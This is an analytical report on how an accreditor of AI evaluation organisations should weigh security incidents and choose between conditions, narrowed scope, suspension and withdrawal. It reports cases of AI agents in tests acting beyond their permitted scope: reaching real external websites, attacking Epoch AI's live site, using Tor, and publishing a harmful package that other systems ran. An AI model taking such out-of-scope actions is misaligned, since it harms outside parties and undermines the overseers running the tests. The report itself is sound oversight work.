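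Other organisations may have better records than the evaluator. Developers can see the queries made with their keys, and victims may have logs of an attack. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents after the July intrusion, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. The article asks whether an evaluator that discovers a faulty configuration three months later could tell a customer which runs had used it. It proposes that every evaluation leave a "receipt", like a software team's record of which version ran, with what settings and with whose approval.

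If missing logs make it impossible to rule out access, the accreditor should assume the worst when deciding whom to protect. Developers should replace any keys that may have been exposed, and affected people should get a warning. But the accreditor shouldn't record a theft that nobody has established. The missing logs are a failing in themselves, and the accreditor can hold the evaluator responsible for them without guessing what the intruder did.

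### Whether anyone can undo the exposure

A developer can replace a stolen key in minutes. This stops further misuse, but the thief keeps the answers they already have. If the key gave access to a model without safeguards, those answers could include working attack code.

An accreditor should treat any credible evidence that model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, have been copied as extremely serious. Whoever has the weights can run the model without the developer's permission, remove its safeguards and make more copies, and nobody can reliably get them back. Such incidents should be rare because evaluators that work through an API never hold the weights.

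Evaluators can undo some exposures more easily than others. An evaluator can replace leaked test tasks at considerable cost, but it can't make a reader forget a hazardous biological method or the layout of a developer's systems. For example, replacing Mercor's passwords would not have removed the knowledge that, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, helped outsiders reach a restricted model.

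After a containment failure, removing Claude Mythos 5's harmful package from the public registry did not undo its effects on the 15 systems that had already run it. Evidence that an incident has been reversed therefore has to include the state of the affected systems. For a key, it should include the developer's confirmation that the old key no longer works.

### Which control failed

The accreditor needs to know whether the failed control also protects other work, and whether a second control backed it up. An incident's name can obscure this. ComplexDiscovery warns against confusing out-of-scope behaviour with a sandbox escape, and the two need different repairs. At AISI the sandbox held, so the repairs concern internet access and live monitoring. AISI says all its other evaluations already had fine-grained network controls. If so, the fault was serious but confined to its cyber ranges,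 and the accreditor could confirm this by inspecting the other evaluations' network settings.

The seriousness of an incident is harder to judge when the explanation for it keeps changing. In its post-mortem, Irregular attributed the match between its fictional company and a real domain to human oversight, but also said that the domain was not widely known and that newly registered domains can overlap with fictional names. Alan Woodward, the computer scientist quoted in The Record, said these explanations imply, respectively, a process failure, an unavoidable limitation and an accident of timing, and that only one could be the actual cause. He also argued that Irregular's plan to recheck its scenarios continuously would directly address only the accident of timing. This is a little harsh, because a second check could also catch a name that a careless first check had missed. An accreditor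 should still ask for the domain's registration date, which would show whether timing could be the explanation.

Some failures that look like one person's mistake have causes in the organisation. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* describes the view among safety researchers that errors are symptoms of deeper problems in a system. For example, METR's later changes to its rules on personal devices suggest that the old rules did not do enough to prevent the researcher's mistake in March. If an evaluator responds only by disciplining the researcher, the accreditor should be more concerned about another incident.

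### How long it went unnoticed

A long delay in detecting an incident allows more harm and is evidence of poor monitoring. The known delays in 2026 ranged from about three days at AISI to about seven months at Irregular, but they aren't strictly comparable because some failures are harder to spot than others.

Irregular makes a reasonable case that its failure was hard to spot. Models in its tests are supposed to attack things, so ordinary monitoring tools flag most of their legitimate actions as suspicious, and the real attacks usually came hundreds of turns into a simulation. Justin Elze of the cybersecurity consultancy TrustedSec was unsympathetic, telling The Record that this was "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing". His view is more convincing, at least for tests that were meant to be offline, because an evaluator can notice that a machine with no permitted internet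 connection is sending data to the internet without interpreting the model's intentions.

Who discovered the incident, and how, also matters. Discovery by a victim or a journalist is usually a worse sign than discovery by the evaluator, so it counts in AISI's favour that its own monitoring detected the incident. But the alert came from an agent's use of Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic, and an agent that used an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. The accreditor should examine both the alert and any earlier warnings that staff missed.

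### Whether it happened again

A second failure matters most when the evaluator already knew about the first. METR was careless to restore its query function in May, but it did not yet know about the bug. Trajectory Labs already knew that its agents had reached Epoch AI's live website when they did it again, which is stronger evidence that its repairs were inadequate.

Counting events can mislead. The discovery of an older incident at Irregular showed that the failure had lasted longer, not that it had returned after a fix, and most of AISI's 19 unsanctioned actions were related. An accreditor should group events that share a cause, then ask when the evaluator learned of that cause and whether the failure returned afterwards. Grouping incidents this way doesn't reduce the harm to each victim.

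### How openly the evaluator acted

Dates are the most useful evidence of an evaluator's openness. The accreditor should compare when the evaluator learned of the incident with when it told each developer, each victim and the accreditor. The accreditor should also check whether the evaluator's account contains claims that someone else could disprove, and whether the evaluator corrected its mistakes.

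A long public statement may contain very little of this. Bloomberg reported that Irregular's chief executive published an 11,000-word post in August that did not address the technical specifics of what had gone wrong. Confidentiality can justify withholding some facts from the public, but not from an accreditor that is bound to secrecy. It is not suspicious for an evaluator to show developers a draft. METR, for example, disclosed that it had shown its post to several AI companies and made minor wording changes.

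Arnold and Llerena warn that companies which volunteer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. They were writing about developers, but the warning applies equally to evaluators. A critic could quote far more from AISI's report than from Irregular's, and an accreditor that judged by the number of admitted failings would rate AISI worse for being thorough. Accreditors should instead ask both the same questions and count any unanswered question against the evaluator.

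### The developer's share of responsibility

Evaluators don't design these tests alone. In the tests at Irregular, Anthropic's prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, and Anthropic says it set no limits on where the model could look for the hidden information. Irregular says its instructions gave the model the target's internal addresses. Both accounts could be true. If so, the model knew where to look but had no clear instruction to look only there.

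Developers also decide whether to lower a model's safeguards. Semafor reports that the companies pointed to a misconfiguration involving Irregular, although they had deliberately switched off safeguards for the tests. AISI could disable the cyber classifiers because the developers treated it as a trusted partner. After the incidents, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of a test, assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and sets expectations for monitoring. This suggests that it did not have firm rules on all these points.

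To divide responsibility fairly, the accreditor can take each failed control in turn and ask four questions:

- Who could change it?
- Who had agreed to check it?
- Who knew how it was actually set?
- Who could have found out with reasonable effort?

A developer's approval should count in the evaluator's favour only if the evaluator described the configuration accurately. Anthropic could not have knowingly approved an open connection at Irregular, for example, because neither company knew about it. The accreditor can find that the developer and the evaluator each failed completely in their own duties, because one party's responsibility doesn't reduce the other's. It should record the developer's failings, including any insistence on an unrealistic deadline, even though it has no power over the developer. Otherwise the evaluator will appear to have caused everything.

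Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This is a good attitude for repairing a system, but an accreditor shouldn't treat the remark as evidence of who was at fault.

### Judging the 2026 incidents

The ratings below apply the factors to the public evidence. They are judgements, and independent reviews could change them.

| Incident | Harm | Future risk | Main reason for the future-risk rating |
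|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March | Low | Medium | Three weeks of misuse, though METR found the theft and the key gave access to little |
| METR, May | None known | Medium | Sensitive outputs in the wrong database, and a faulty function put back online |
| Irregular | High for the outside companies | High until someone independent has checked the repair | Up to seven months unnoticed, and an incomplete public explanation |
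| AISI | Low | High for cyber tests with open internet access, lower elsewhere | No live monitoring, and only human vigilance prevented worse |
| Trajectory Labs | Low | High | The agents reached the live website again after the first repair |

### How much an incident should change the accreditor's mind

Even a well-run evaluator will have an incident eventually, so an accreditor needs some idea of how strongly an incident indicates weak security. To use invented figures, suppose one evaluator in five has weak security. In a given year, the chance of an incident that someone else detects is 0.5 for a weak evaluator and 0.1 for a sound one. The chance that an evaluator reports a problem itself is 0.2 for a weak one and 0.3 for a sound one, because sound evaluators have fewer problems but detect a much larger share of them.

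| | Weak evaluators | Sound evaluators | Total | Share that are weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All evaluators | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |
| Incident detected by someone else | 20 × 0.5 = 10 | 80 × 0.1 = 8 | 18 | 10 ÷ 18, about 56% |
| Problem reported by the evaluator | 20 × 0.2 = 4 | 80 × 0.3 = 24 | 28 | 4 ÷ 28, about 14% |

A detected incident raises the chance that an evaluator has weak security from 20% to about 56%. But 8 of the 18 evaluators in that row are sound, so an accreditor that treated every such incident as proof of weak security would be wrong 44% of the time. A report from the evaluator lowers the chance to about 14%, because in this example sound evaluators are more likely to send one.

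The result for reports depends heavily on the assumed probability that a weak evaluator reports. If that probability were 0.4 instead of 0.2, a report would raise the chance that the evaluator is weak to 25%. The report's content also matters. A report of a near miss that the evaluator's own monitoring caught is reassuring, but a report that a key to an unguarded model was missing for six months is not. An evaluator that reports only after a journalist calls belongs in the middle row.

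The assumed share of weak evaluators matters just as much. A detected incident would raise the chance that an evaluator is weak from 50% to 83% if half of all evaluators were weak, but from 5% to about 21% if only one in twenty were. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for AI evaluators.

#### Repeat incidents

On the same figures, an evaluator that has had one incident is more likely to have another. Before any incident, the chance of a detected one in a given year is 18%. After one incident, if nothing is repaired, the chance of another the following year is 0.56 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 0.1, or about 32%. Two incidents in two years would raise the chance that the evaluator is weak to about 86%. This assumes that the incidents are independent apart from the evaluator's general security, so two incidents caused by the same unrepaired fault should not be counted separately.

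Data on repeat breaches could test this prediction, but a high repeat rate would not by itself prove that breached organisations are careless. Large or valuable targets attract more attacks, and organisations that monitor well detect more of them. A fair comparison would match organisations on size, how often attackers target them and how well they detect intrusions. Too few evaluators have known incidents to make this comparison. Until better evidence exists, an accreditor should treat a repeat breach as a reason to examine the repair closely, but should not assume that a breached evaluator will be breached again.

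### When an evaluator has reason to report

Consider an evaluator that has discovered a problem and cares only about minimising its penalty. It will report if:

penalty after reporting < chance of discovery × penalty for concealment

If an evaluator that conceals an incident has a 20% chance of being discovered, and discovery brings a 12-month suspension, its expected suspension is 0.20 × 12 = 2.4 months. A longer suspension for reporting honestly, such as three months, would give it a reason to stay silent.

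The accreditor can raise the limit by getting better at discovering incidents itself. If spot checks of logs raised the chance of discovery to 50%, the limit would be six months. The chance is far lower for near misses, because there may be no victim or missing property. At 2%, the limit is about a week. This is a strong argument for imposing practically no penalty on an evaluator that reports a near miss.

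Publicity lowers the limit on the penalty for a reported incident. Suppose that news of an incident loses the evaluator as much business as a two-month suspension, however the news gets out. An evaluator that conceals an incident then loses 0.20 × (12 + 2) = 2.8 months of business on average. One that reports it loses two months plus the penalty, so the penalty has to stay below 0.8 months for reporting to be the better option. Keeping reports confidential would prevent much of the loss from publicity, although developers and victims would still need to know.

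Real evaluators also care about safety, their reputation and their own staff, who may report a concealed incident themselves. More seriously, the formula applies only to incidents the evaluator knows about. If an accreditor punishes concealment but not ignorance, an evaluator can protect itself by not looking for incidents. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem for developers, which is that if a duty to report arises only from risk assessments, and those assessments have no minimum standard, a company has an incentive to skip them or do them badly. An accreditor therefore has to require adequate logs and monitoring as well as honesty.

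### Aviation's reporting programmes

Aviation has offered leniency for reports longer than any other relevant field. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the US programme in *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report safety problems to NASA, a third party, and the FAA normally can't see the reports.

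A pilot who has broken a rule can avoid a fine or licence suspension by filing a report. Under the FAA conditions quoted in Rotor & Wing International, the violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence. The pilot must also have had no violation in the previous five years and have reported within 10 days. CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* adds that the 10 days can run from when the pilot became aware of the violation or should have been aware of it. An accreditor could use similar wording so that evaluators don't benefit from failing to look for incidents.

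Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program* explains that the programme waives the sanction but leaves in place any FAA finding that the pilot broke the rule. This would suit AI evaluators well, because the accreditor could keep a record of the failure and take it into account if it happened again.

The programme has received more than 1.5 million reports since 1976, according to Aero Crew News' *Searching for Safety in the Airline Industry Part Two*. This is fairly good evidence that people will report to an independent body when doing so protects them, though many of those reports may not have involved a violation. It is much weaker evidence that leniency makes flying safer. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2021) says voluntary reporting has contributed significantly to the industry's safety record, but the FAA runs these programmes, and aircraft, training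 and air traffic control also improved over the same decades.

Independent researchers are positive but more cautious. *Secondary learning and the unintended benefits of collaborative mechanisms* (Mills and Reiss, 2014) describes how disclosure programmes give regulators valuable information about risks and violations. In a 2010 study of three such programmes for the IBM Center for The Business of Government, Mills concluded that they made a worthwhile contribution to airline safety as a complement to ordinary regulation. An accreditor can't determine from either finding whether the penalty after a report should be zero, two or six months.

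Several differences limit the comparison. NASA can hide who sent a report because there are so many pilots, but there are so few frontier evaluators that a description of the test would often identify the sender. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, which might work for near misses but not for a stolen key that a developer has to revoke immediately. Ten days is also far too long to wait for a report of such a theft. Because the FAA excludes accidents, its experience is little evidence for leniency after serious harm.

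Protection from penalties may not be enough to keep evaluators reporting incidents. Pierobon (2026) argues in *Trusting the Process* that voluntary reporting works only if people believe it will produce a meaningful response. An evaluator has little reason to report again if it reports a flaw in a widely used test environment and later sees another evaluator suffer the same failure.

### The case against leniency

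Leniency can make a regulator too trusting. Mills and Reiss (2017), in *The role of trust in the regulation of complex and high-risk industries*, argue that the FAA's voluntary programmes need trust, but that trust can also lead regulators to ignore warning signs and miss problems. Their example is Southwest Airlines, which tried to avoid sanctions over missed safety requirements on its Boeing 737s by disclosing the violations itself, as AviationPros' *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58* recounts. Southwest didn't qualify because airlines have to disclose a violation before the FAA learns of it, and whistleblowers inside the FAA had already raised these.

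An accreditor of AI evaluators would be at least as exposed to this danger, because it would oversee a few organisations whose staff it knew well and might depend on them for technical advice. After several frank reports from the same evaluator, it could start to treat frankness as a substitute for security.

Leniency may also weaken prevention, because an evaluator that can escape any penalty by reporting has less reason to pay for good isolation and monitoring. The companies that its tests harm gain little from its honesty afterwards. Leniency can also make a report less useful as evidence about the evaluator. In the invented example, a report was reassuring because sound evaluators sent more reports. If a promise of immunity persuaded weak evaluators to report with probability 0.4, a report would become a warning sign. The accreditor would still learn about more incidents, which is probably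 the greater benefit, but it could no longer infer much from the fact that an evaluator had reported.

These objections are strong against unconditional immunity, but much weaker against a reduced penalty for an evaluator that promptly and fully reports an inadvertent failure before the accreditor knows about it. Accreditors should also copy an exception the FAA keeps. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* notes that the regulator can refuse leniency and shut a company down if the disclosure puts the company's qualification to do the work in doubt. An evaluator deserves credit for honestly reporting that it can't contain a dangerous model, but the report doesn't fix that inability.

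## Choosing between conditions, a narrower scope, suspension and withdrawal

The accreditor can let work continue under conditions, such as a spending limit on every key. It can also narrow the scope of the accreditation, suspend it or withdraw it. The right choice depends on more than how serious the incident was. An evaluator may cause serious harm through one faulty test setup and still be the right organisation for its other work, while the loss of a nearly worthless key may reveal a weakness in everything an evaluator does.

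The accreditor should choose the mildest measure that prevents sensitive work from relying on the failed control until someone has checked the repair. Usually that will mean conditions or a narrower scope. Suspension should be automatic only for a short list of events in which waiting for a judgement would be dangerous.

### The case for automatic suspension

A fixed rule could impose a three-month suspension for every confirmed leak or containment failure, whatever the cause. Evaluators would know the penalty in advance and could not hope to argue their way out of it, so their managers would have a clear reason to pay for isolation and monitoring. Developers might share more sensitive models if they knew that a careless evaluator would certainly be suspended. The rule would also help protect against favoritism by the accreditor, because officials find it easier to penalize a friend when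 a rule requires it than when they have discretion.

The deterrence argument is weaker than it looks, because a flat penalty gives an evaluator no extra reason to guard its most dangerous material. Suppose an evaluator has a 10% chance each year of losing a key to public models and a 2% chance of losing a key to a model without safeguards, and has the resources to halve only one of these risks. A flat penalty gives it more reason to halve the first, because that prevents more incidents, even though losing the second key would be more dangerous.

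| Penalty | Suspension avoided, on average, by protecting the public-model key | Suspension avoided, on average, by protecting the sensitive key |
|---|---|---|
| Three months for either loss | 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 months | 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 months |
| About a week for the public-model key, 12 months for the sensitive one | 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125 months | 0.01 × 12 = 0.12 months |

Under the flat penalty, an evaluator that wants to avoid suspension should spend its money on the key that matters less.

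A fixed rule is also less clear in practice than on paper, because people would argue about what counts as an incident. METR calls its March theft a near miss, although an outsider used the key for three weeks. Under an automatic rule, that label could decide whether an evaluator loses three months' work, so evaluators would hire lawyers to defend it. The rule may not give developers confidence either, because three months can pass without anyone fixing the fault.

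The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which accredits the laboratories that test athletes' samples, combines automatic and discretionary measures. Its standard for those laboratories, the *ISL* (2021), assigns penalty points for errors. If a laboratory reaches the maximum, or wrongly reports a positive test that has consequences for an athlete, WADA's expert group must recommend a restriction, a suspension or revocation. The laboratory can't contest a recommended restriction or suspension before the disciplinary committee, but it can appeal after the decision. For other failures, the experts weigh how serious the problem is.

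WADA can automate part of its system because it sends laboratories samples whose contents it knows and counts the mistakes. Nobody can count security lapses in the same way. An automatic rule for AI evaluators should therefore depend on events that someone can confirm quickly:

- credible evidence that an outsider copied model weights held by the evaluator
- an intruder's control of staff accounts or another system on which all sensitive work relies
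- the return of a failure that the evaluator had declared repaired
- work carried out in breach of an existing restriction

Each of these should trigger an immediate but provisional suspension of sensitive work, which the accreditor then confirms, narrows or lifts. All other cases call for a graded response.

### Can the accreditor remove the failed control?

Narrowing the scope protects people only if the failed control applies just to the work that the accreditor removes. Suppose an evaluator mishandles biology transcripts. If the transcripts are on a separate system with its own accounts, the accreditor can remove biological testing and keep cyber testing accredited. But if both teams log in through one account system and an intruder has an administrator's password, the intruder can still get in after biological testing is removed.

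To find out, the accreditor can list the evaluator's controls and mark which work relies on each. The table below shows such a list for an invented evaluator.

| Control that failed | Software tasks on public models | Cyber tests with safeguards off | Biology tests | Smallest removal that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet filter on the cyber test machines | No | Yes | No | Cyber tests |
| Store for sensitive transcripts | No | Yes | Yes | Both kinds of sensitive test, or only the storage of their transcripts |
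| Staff login system | Yes | Yes | Yes | All work, until the evaluator has rebuilt the system |
| Manager who approves exceptions to the security rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | All work, or that manager's power to approve exceptions |

An evaluator's own diagram is weak evidence that its systems are separate. An assessor should try to open the biology data store with a cyber researcher's account, and check whether alerts from the different systems go to the same person. If nobody can demonstrate that a control is separate, the accreditor should treat it as shared.

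Good security practice can create shared controls. METR manages staff identities centrally, which makes it easier to enforce strong logins and revoke someone's access. In May, the attackers tried passwords stolen elsewhere against its login providers and requested tokens that would have let them act through METR accounts. Both attempts failed. If the attackers had taken over the central login, removing one subject from its scope would not have helped, though METR's information barriers might have limited the damage.

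Shared management is harder to assess than a shared network. If a researcher breaks a sensible rule, that may be little evidence of problems in other teams. But if a manager knew and allowed it, the same manager may have allowed similar shortcuts elsewhere, so the accreditor should look for them before it agrees to narrow the scope.

#### Restrictions on anti-doping laboratories

WADA already applies a version of this test. If a failure affects only one method or one class of banned substance outside a laboratory's standard set of tests, WADA can impose an "analytical testing restriction" on that work. If the failure affects the standard set, WADA suspends the laboratory instead, because every sample of that kind would be affected. WADA can still let a suspended laboratory analyse blood for athletes' long-term records if the failure doesn't affect that work.

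A restriction can be mild. In April 2021 the Bucharest laboratory told WADA that it couldn't update a method it used to analyse carbon isotopes in time for new technical requirements. WADA restricted that method from 1 May for up to six months, stating that the laboratory had not underperformed, and later extended the restriction. An AI evaluator that knows its transcript store is out of date should be able to ask for a restriction on the same terms before anything leaks.

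Restrictions are easier to manage in anti-doping than they would be in AI testing. A restricted laboratory must send the affected analyses to another laboratory, and has 30 days to arrange the transfer of samples at its own expense. An AI evaluator that passed secret tasks to a rival would expose them to more people, and the rival might not know how to run them. WADA's rules mainly address wrong results, so they support narrowing the scope by method but offer little help in judging how far a thief got.

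#### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued the digital certificates browsers use to check websites' identities. Its collapse shows what happens when a supposed separation isn't real. In the summer of 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google that someone used to spy on people in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July but had not made it public when the news came out in late August.

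Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, at first exempted the branch of the business that served the Dutch government, because the government believed that branch was safe. The government withdrew its assurance within days, and Mozilla removed the exemption. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that DigiNotar's certificate servers all belonged to one Windows domain, so an attacker with a single stolen login could reach them all. The Dutch telecoms regulator ended DigiNotar's registration as an issuer of qualified certificates in mid-September, and the company went bankrupt days later.

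The exception for government certificates narrowed the scope by customer, and it failed because the customers shared a network. But the case doesn't justify withdrawal after every breach. A certificate company sells almost nothing but assurance of identity, and one false certificate can deceive users anywhere, whereas a key stolen from an evaluator doesn't falsify its reports. Customers could also buy certificates elsewhere fairly quickly. DigiNotar's silence made its position worse too, and it is hard to tell from public accounts how much the silence mattered compared with the breach. An accreditor should read the regulator's decision before citing the case to support withdrawal.

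### Ways to narrow the scope

Security controls usually depend on how sensitive the material is and which machines hold it, so dividing an evaluator's work by the subject of each test is often the least useful way to do it, though it is the most obvious.

The US system for companies that handle classified information has better terms for what a company may do. *§ 117.3 Acronyms and Definitions*, in the US government's online regulations (eCFR), describes eligibility for access up to a stated level of classification, which may be broad or limited to specific contracts, agencies or circumstances. Some categories, such as data on nuclear weapons, can carry extra requirements. Eligibility for access doesn't by itself authorize a company to store classified information. An accreditor could adopt all these distinctions, and the one between access and storage would be especially helpful after a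 leak.

#### By access level

The accreditor could let an evaluator keep working with public models but not unreleased ones. This works if the evaluator keeps the two separate, as METR tries to do with its four categories.

The boundary needs careful wording. METR acknowledges that finer distinctions increasingly matter, such as models that a developer offers only to customers whose identity it has checked. It places public models with "zero data retention", where the developer keeps no prompts or outputs, in the less sensitive half of its scheme. After a theft, an accreditor might treat these models more strictly, because the developer would have less evidence of what the thief had asked them.

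Access restrictions also need separate credentials for each evaluator. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, researchers often share a single access point with other testers. If they also share a key, the developer can't revoke one evaluator's access without interrupting the others.

#### By data type

An evaluator that stored sensitive outputs in the wrong database could keep testing the model but lose permission to store the model's hidden chain of thought. The developer could hold the transcripts and let the evaluator read them remotely, so that a later breach of the evaluator would expose less. Because the evaluator would then depend on the developer for its evidence, the developer should agree not to alter or delete the files, and someone else should keep a record that would reveal any changes.

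#### By location

The accreditor could require sensitive work to take place on the developer's machines or premises. That is the right restriction if the evaluator's own network failed. It would not address careless test instructions or an untrustworthy employee, because the evaluator could still use the same instructions and staff there.

#### By safeguard setting

Removing tests with safeguards off from an evaluator's scope reduces what a model can do if it acts outside its test environment, and what a thief can do with a stolen key. It does not fully address containment failures. At Trajectory Labs, agents attacked Epoch AI's website even though the developer's safeguards were on.

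A ban on internet connections would address that danger more directly, but it would make some tests less informative. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it can be less realistic. That argument is fair when applied to the long-term design of tests, but it is a weak reason to leave the connection open before anyone can explain why the last control failed.

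Combining these restrictions gives a more precise result than any one of them. Suppose an evaluator's scope reads "cybersecurity and software tests on any model". After a leak from its transcript store and a containment failure, the accreditor could replace it with:

- software tests on released models with their usual safeguards
- cybersecurity tests only on the developer's machines, with no route to the internet
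- no storage of transcripts from unreleased models

The accreditor should then ask each developer to confirm that the evaluator's permissions match the new scope, because changing the written scope doesn't disable any access keys.

### Suspension and withdrawal

Suspension is appropriate when a shared control has failed, when nobody knows which control failed, or when the evaluator can't operate safely during the repair. The accreditor should state what the evaluator has to do to end the suspension. Withdrawal is appropriate when the accreditor no longer expects the evaluator's problems to be corrected, or can no longer trust what the evaluator tells it.

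US classified contracting also distinguishes suspension from withdrawal. The Department of the Air Force's *National Industrial Security Program* (2026), a manual for government bodies that use cleared companies, treats invalidation, revalidation and revocation of a company's clearance as separate procedures. Invalidation is temporary, and revalidation reverses it. Revocation ends the company's eligibility.

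According to a notice published by the US Department of Energy, invalidation barred one company from winning further classified contracts or receiving further classified information, except information it needed for its current contracts. The invalidation happened because the company's senior manager had withdrawn his application for a personal clearance and the company had no acceptable plan for dealing with the gap, not because of a breach.

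This arrangement protects government projects from sudden interruption, but an AI evaluator may need the reverse. If a key has leaked or a test environment is open to the internet, the danger is in the evaluator's current work, and new work on a developer's premises might be safer. An accreditor should adopt the distinction between temporary and final loss, but decide case by case whether current tests can continue. The government also has more control than an AI accreditor, because it can withhold the classified information as well as the clearance.

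Withdrawal must cover the material the evaluator still holds. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *§ 95.23 Termination of facility clearance*, a licensee's clearance ends when its facility no longer needs classified material or when the NRC decides that continued clearance is not in the interest of national security, and the NRC must notify the licensee in writing. Where the need has ended, the NRC's *§ 95.53 Termination of facility clearance* requires the licensee to hand over the classified material or destroy it. An AI accreditor should require the evaluator to do the same with developers' documents, transcripts and weights, once investigators have copied the evidence they need.

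Most withdrawals should follow a failed suspension. Reuters reports that WADA suspended the Athens laboratory for six months in October 2019, after a site visit found that it did not meet the standard. WADA extended the suspension to 12 months, then by another six, and eventually revoked the accreditation. The underlying problem was a lack of institutional support and investment, which a laboratory's staff can't fix alone. The case supports giving an organisation time, but a suspended AI evaluator would probably lose its staff and its developers long before 18 months had passed. An accreditor shouldn't keep extending a suspension once it has concluded that the evaluator can't afford the repair.

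WADA's grounds for revoking a laboratory's accreditation are a useful starting list for AI evaluators. They include repeated suspensions, failure to correct a fault by the end of a suspension, refusal to cooperate, serious ethical violations, and testing samples while suspended. Most concern how the laboratory behaved after the first failure, or whether it kept failing. Withdrawing an AI evaluator's accreditation should usually depend on the same things, but dishonesty can justify withdrawal after a single incident.

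#### USIS and KeyPoint

Two companies that ran background checks for the US government had breaches at about the same time, and the government treated them very differently. USIS, then the largest such contractor, reported an intrusion in 2014 that may have exposed the records of at least 25,000 government employees. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), its main customer, stopped USIS's work in August and decided in September not to renew its contracts. In December, OPM warned more than 48,000 employees that a breach at KeyPoint Government Solutions might have exposed their data, but it kept using KeyPoint.

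The number of people affected doesn't explain the difference. The government was already suing USIS for allegedly passing off unfinished background checks as complete, so OPM had other reasons to distrust it. Once USIS was gone, OPM had fewer companies to choose from, which may have made it more reluctant to lose another. In 2015 OPM disclosed that intruders had entered its own network with a stolen KeyPoint credential. Dropping KeyPoint in December might not have prevented the attack, because the intruders had used the credential months earlier.

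OPM was a customer choosing suppliers, so the two cases are closer to a developer's decision about access than to an accreditor's decision about status. They are also weak evidence for treating evaluators either severely or leniently, because the companies differed in more than their breaches. They do show that two decisions can look arbitrary when outsiders can't compare the reasons for them. An accreditor that suspends one evaluator and attaches conditions to another should record which control failed at each, whether other work relied on that control, and whether a shortage of alternatives affected the decision. A shortage can justify letting an evaluator continue under supervision, but it doesn't make the evaluator's systems any safer.

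### A proposed decision table

The table below is a proposal that draws on the precedents and the separability test. No AI accreditor uses it. If more than one row applies, the accreditor should use the strictest one.

| What the accreditor finds | Proposed measure | Work that can continue |
|---|---|---|
| A near miss, with the cause known and the repair checked | No change, or conditions such as better logging | All of it |
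| A leak or containment failure in a control that belongs to one kind of work | Remove that work; attach conditions to anything similar | Work that demonstrably doesn't rely on the control |
| A failed control that several subjects share, but only for sensitive material | Remove the access level, data type or safeguard setting concerned | Work with public models and public information |
| A failed control that all work shares, or a cause nobody can identify | Suspend the whole accreditation | None, except supervised work on the developer's systems if it avoids the fault |
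| Credible evidence of stolen weights | Suspend all sensitive work immediately, then investigate whether anything else is safe | Work with public models, if it uses separate accounts and machines |
| Deliberate deception, work in breach of a restriction, or failure to repair by the final deadline | Suspend, and begin withdrawal | None |

The amount of harm doesn't by itself determine the sanction. A containment failure that badly damages an outside company may still come from a control the accreditor can isolate. In that case, the accreditor should remove the work that relies on that control from the evaluator's scope, and restore it only if the evaluator helps the company.

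An evaluator that reports its own incident promptly and honestly should get a smaller penalty for its past conduct, but reporting shouldn't move the incident to a milder row, because people still need protection from any continuing danger. In practice, the smaller penalty could mean a faster review, no extra suspension after the repair, and a public notice stating that the evaluator reported the problem itself.

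### Three illustrations

Applying the table to METR's and Irregular's incidents shows how it would work, but the results are not verdicts on either organisation, because an accreditor would have evidence that the public lacks.

#### METR's near miss in May

The two controls that failed were the sorting of outputs by sensitivity and the limits on public queries. Neither was related to the subject of METR's tests. If an accreditor had responded by removing software tasks from METR's scope, it would have cut METR's most valuable work and left the database exposed.

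In May, before METR understood the problem, a sensible measure would have been to restrict its scope by data type. The restriction would have let METR keep testing models but barred it from connecting any store of unpublished outputs to a public service. METR would also have had to search its databases for other misplaced files and have someone outside the organization check the results.

METR has since separated its public applications from its internal systems, shortened the life of its credentials and reduced some permissions. If an assessor confirmed that the separation works, the first row of the table would apply, and conditions on logging and on restoring disabled services would be enough. If there were evidence that an outsider had downloaded the sensitive outputs, the incident would be a leak rather than a near miss, and the accreditor would need to examine everything else in the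 same store much more closely.

#### Irregular's containment failure

The control that failed governed internet access in Irregular's cyber simulations. Several developers' tests relied on it, so removing only one developer's work from the scope would have been as mistaken as Mozilla's exception for the Dutch government. The second row applies, so the accreditor would remove cyber tests run with safeguards off, for every developer, unless the machines had no route to the internet. It would restore the removed tests once an independent assessor had checked the controls across different scenarios.

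Since Irregular specialises in cyber tests, this narrower scope might harm it nearly as much as a suspension. But the narrower scope would be more accurate, because Irregular could still run offline tests and developers would know exactly which setup was in doubt.

Irregular's incomplete public explanation isn't a reason to begin withdrawal, because the public evidence doesn't show that Irregular lied to anyone. The last row could apply if Irregular had withheld an affected developer's name from an accreditor that was entitled to know it. Anthropic's share of the responsibility would not change the restriction, because a neglected control is just as unsafe when two parties are at fault.

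#### An invented theft of model weights

Suppose an evaluator holds a copy of an unreleased model on its own servers for white-box tests. The model has 200 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, so its weights take up 400 gigabytes. On Monday, a security engineer finds that an administrator's account sent 410 gigabytes to an unknown server over ten hours on Saturday night, while the administrator was asleep.

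Nobody has proved what the files were, but their size fits, and the accreditor shouldn't wait for proof. It suspends all the evaluator's sensitive work that day. Since the intruder had an administrator's account, work with public models can continue only if it uses different accounts and machines. The developer is told at once and removes the evaluator's access to its other models.

The suspension doesn't have to end in withdrawal, which would not recover the weights. If the intruder used a previously unknown software flaw and the evaluator reported the intrusion within an hour, the evaluator might regain most of its scope but permanently lose permission to hold weights. It could inspect models on developers' premises instead. Withdrawal would be justified if the administrator had no second login factor and the evaluator had told the accreditor that everyone did.

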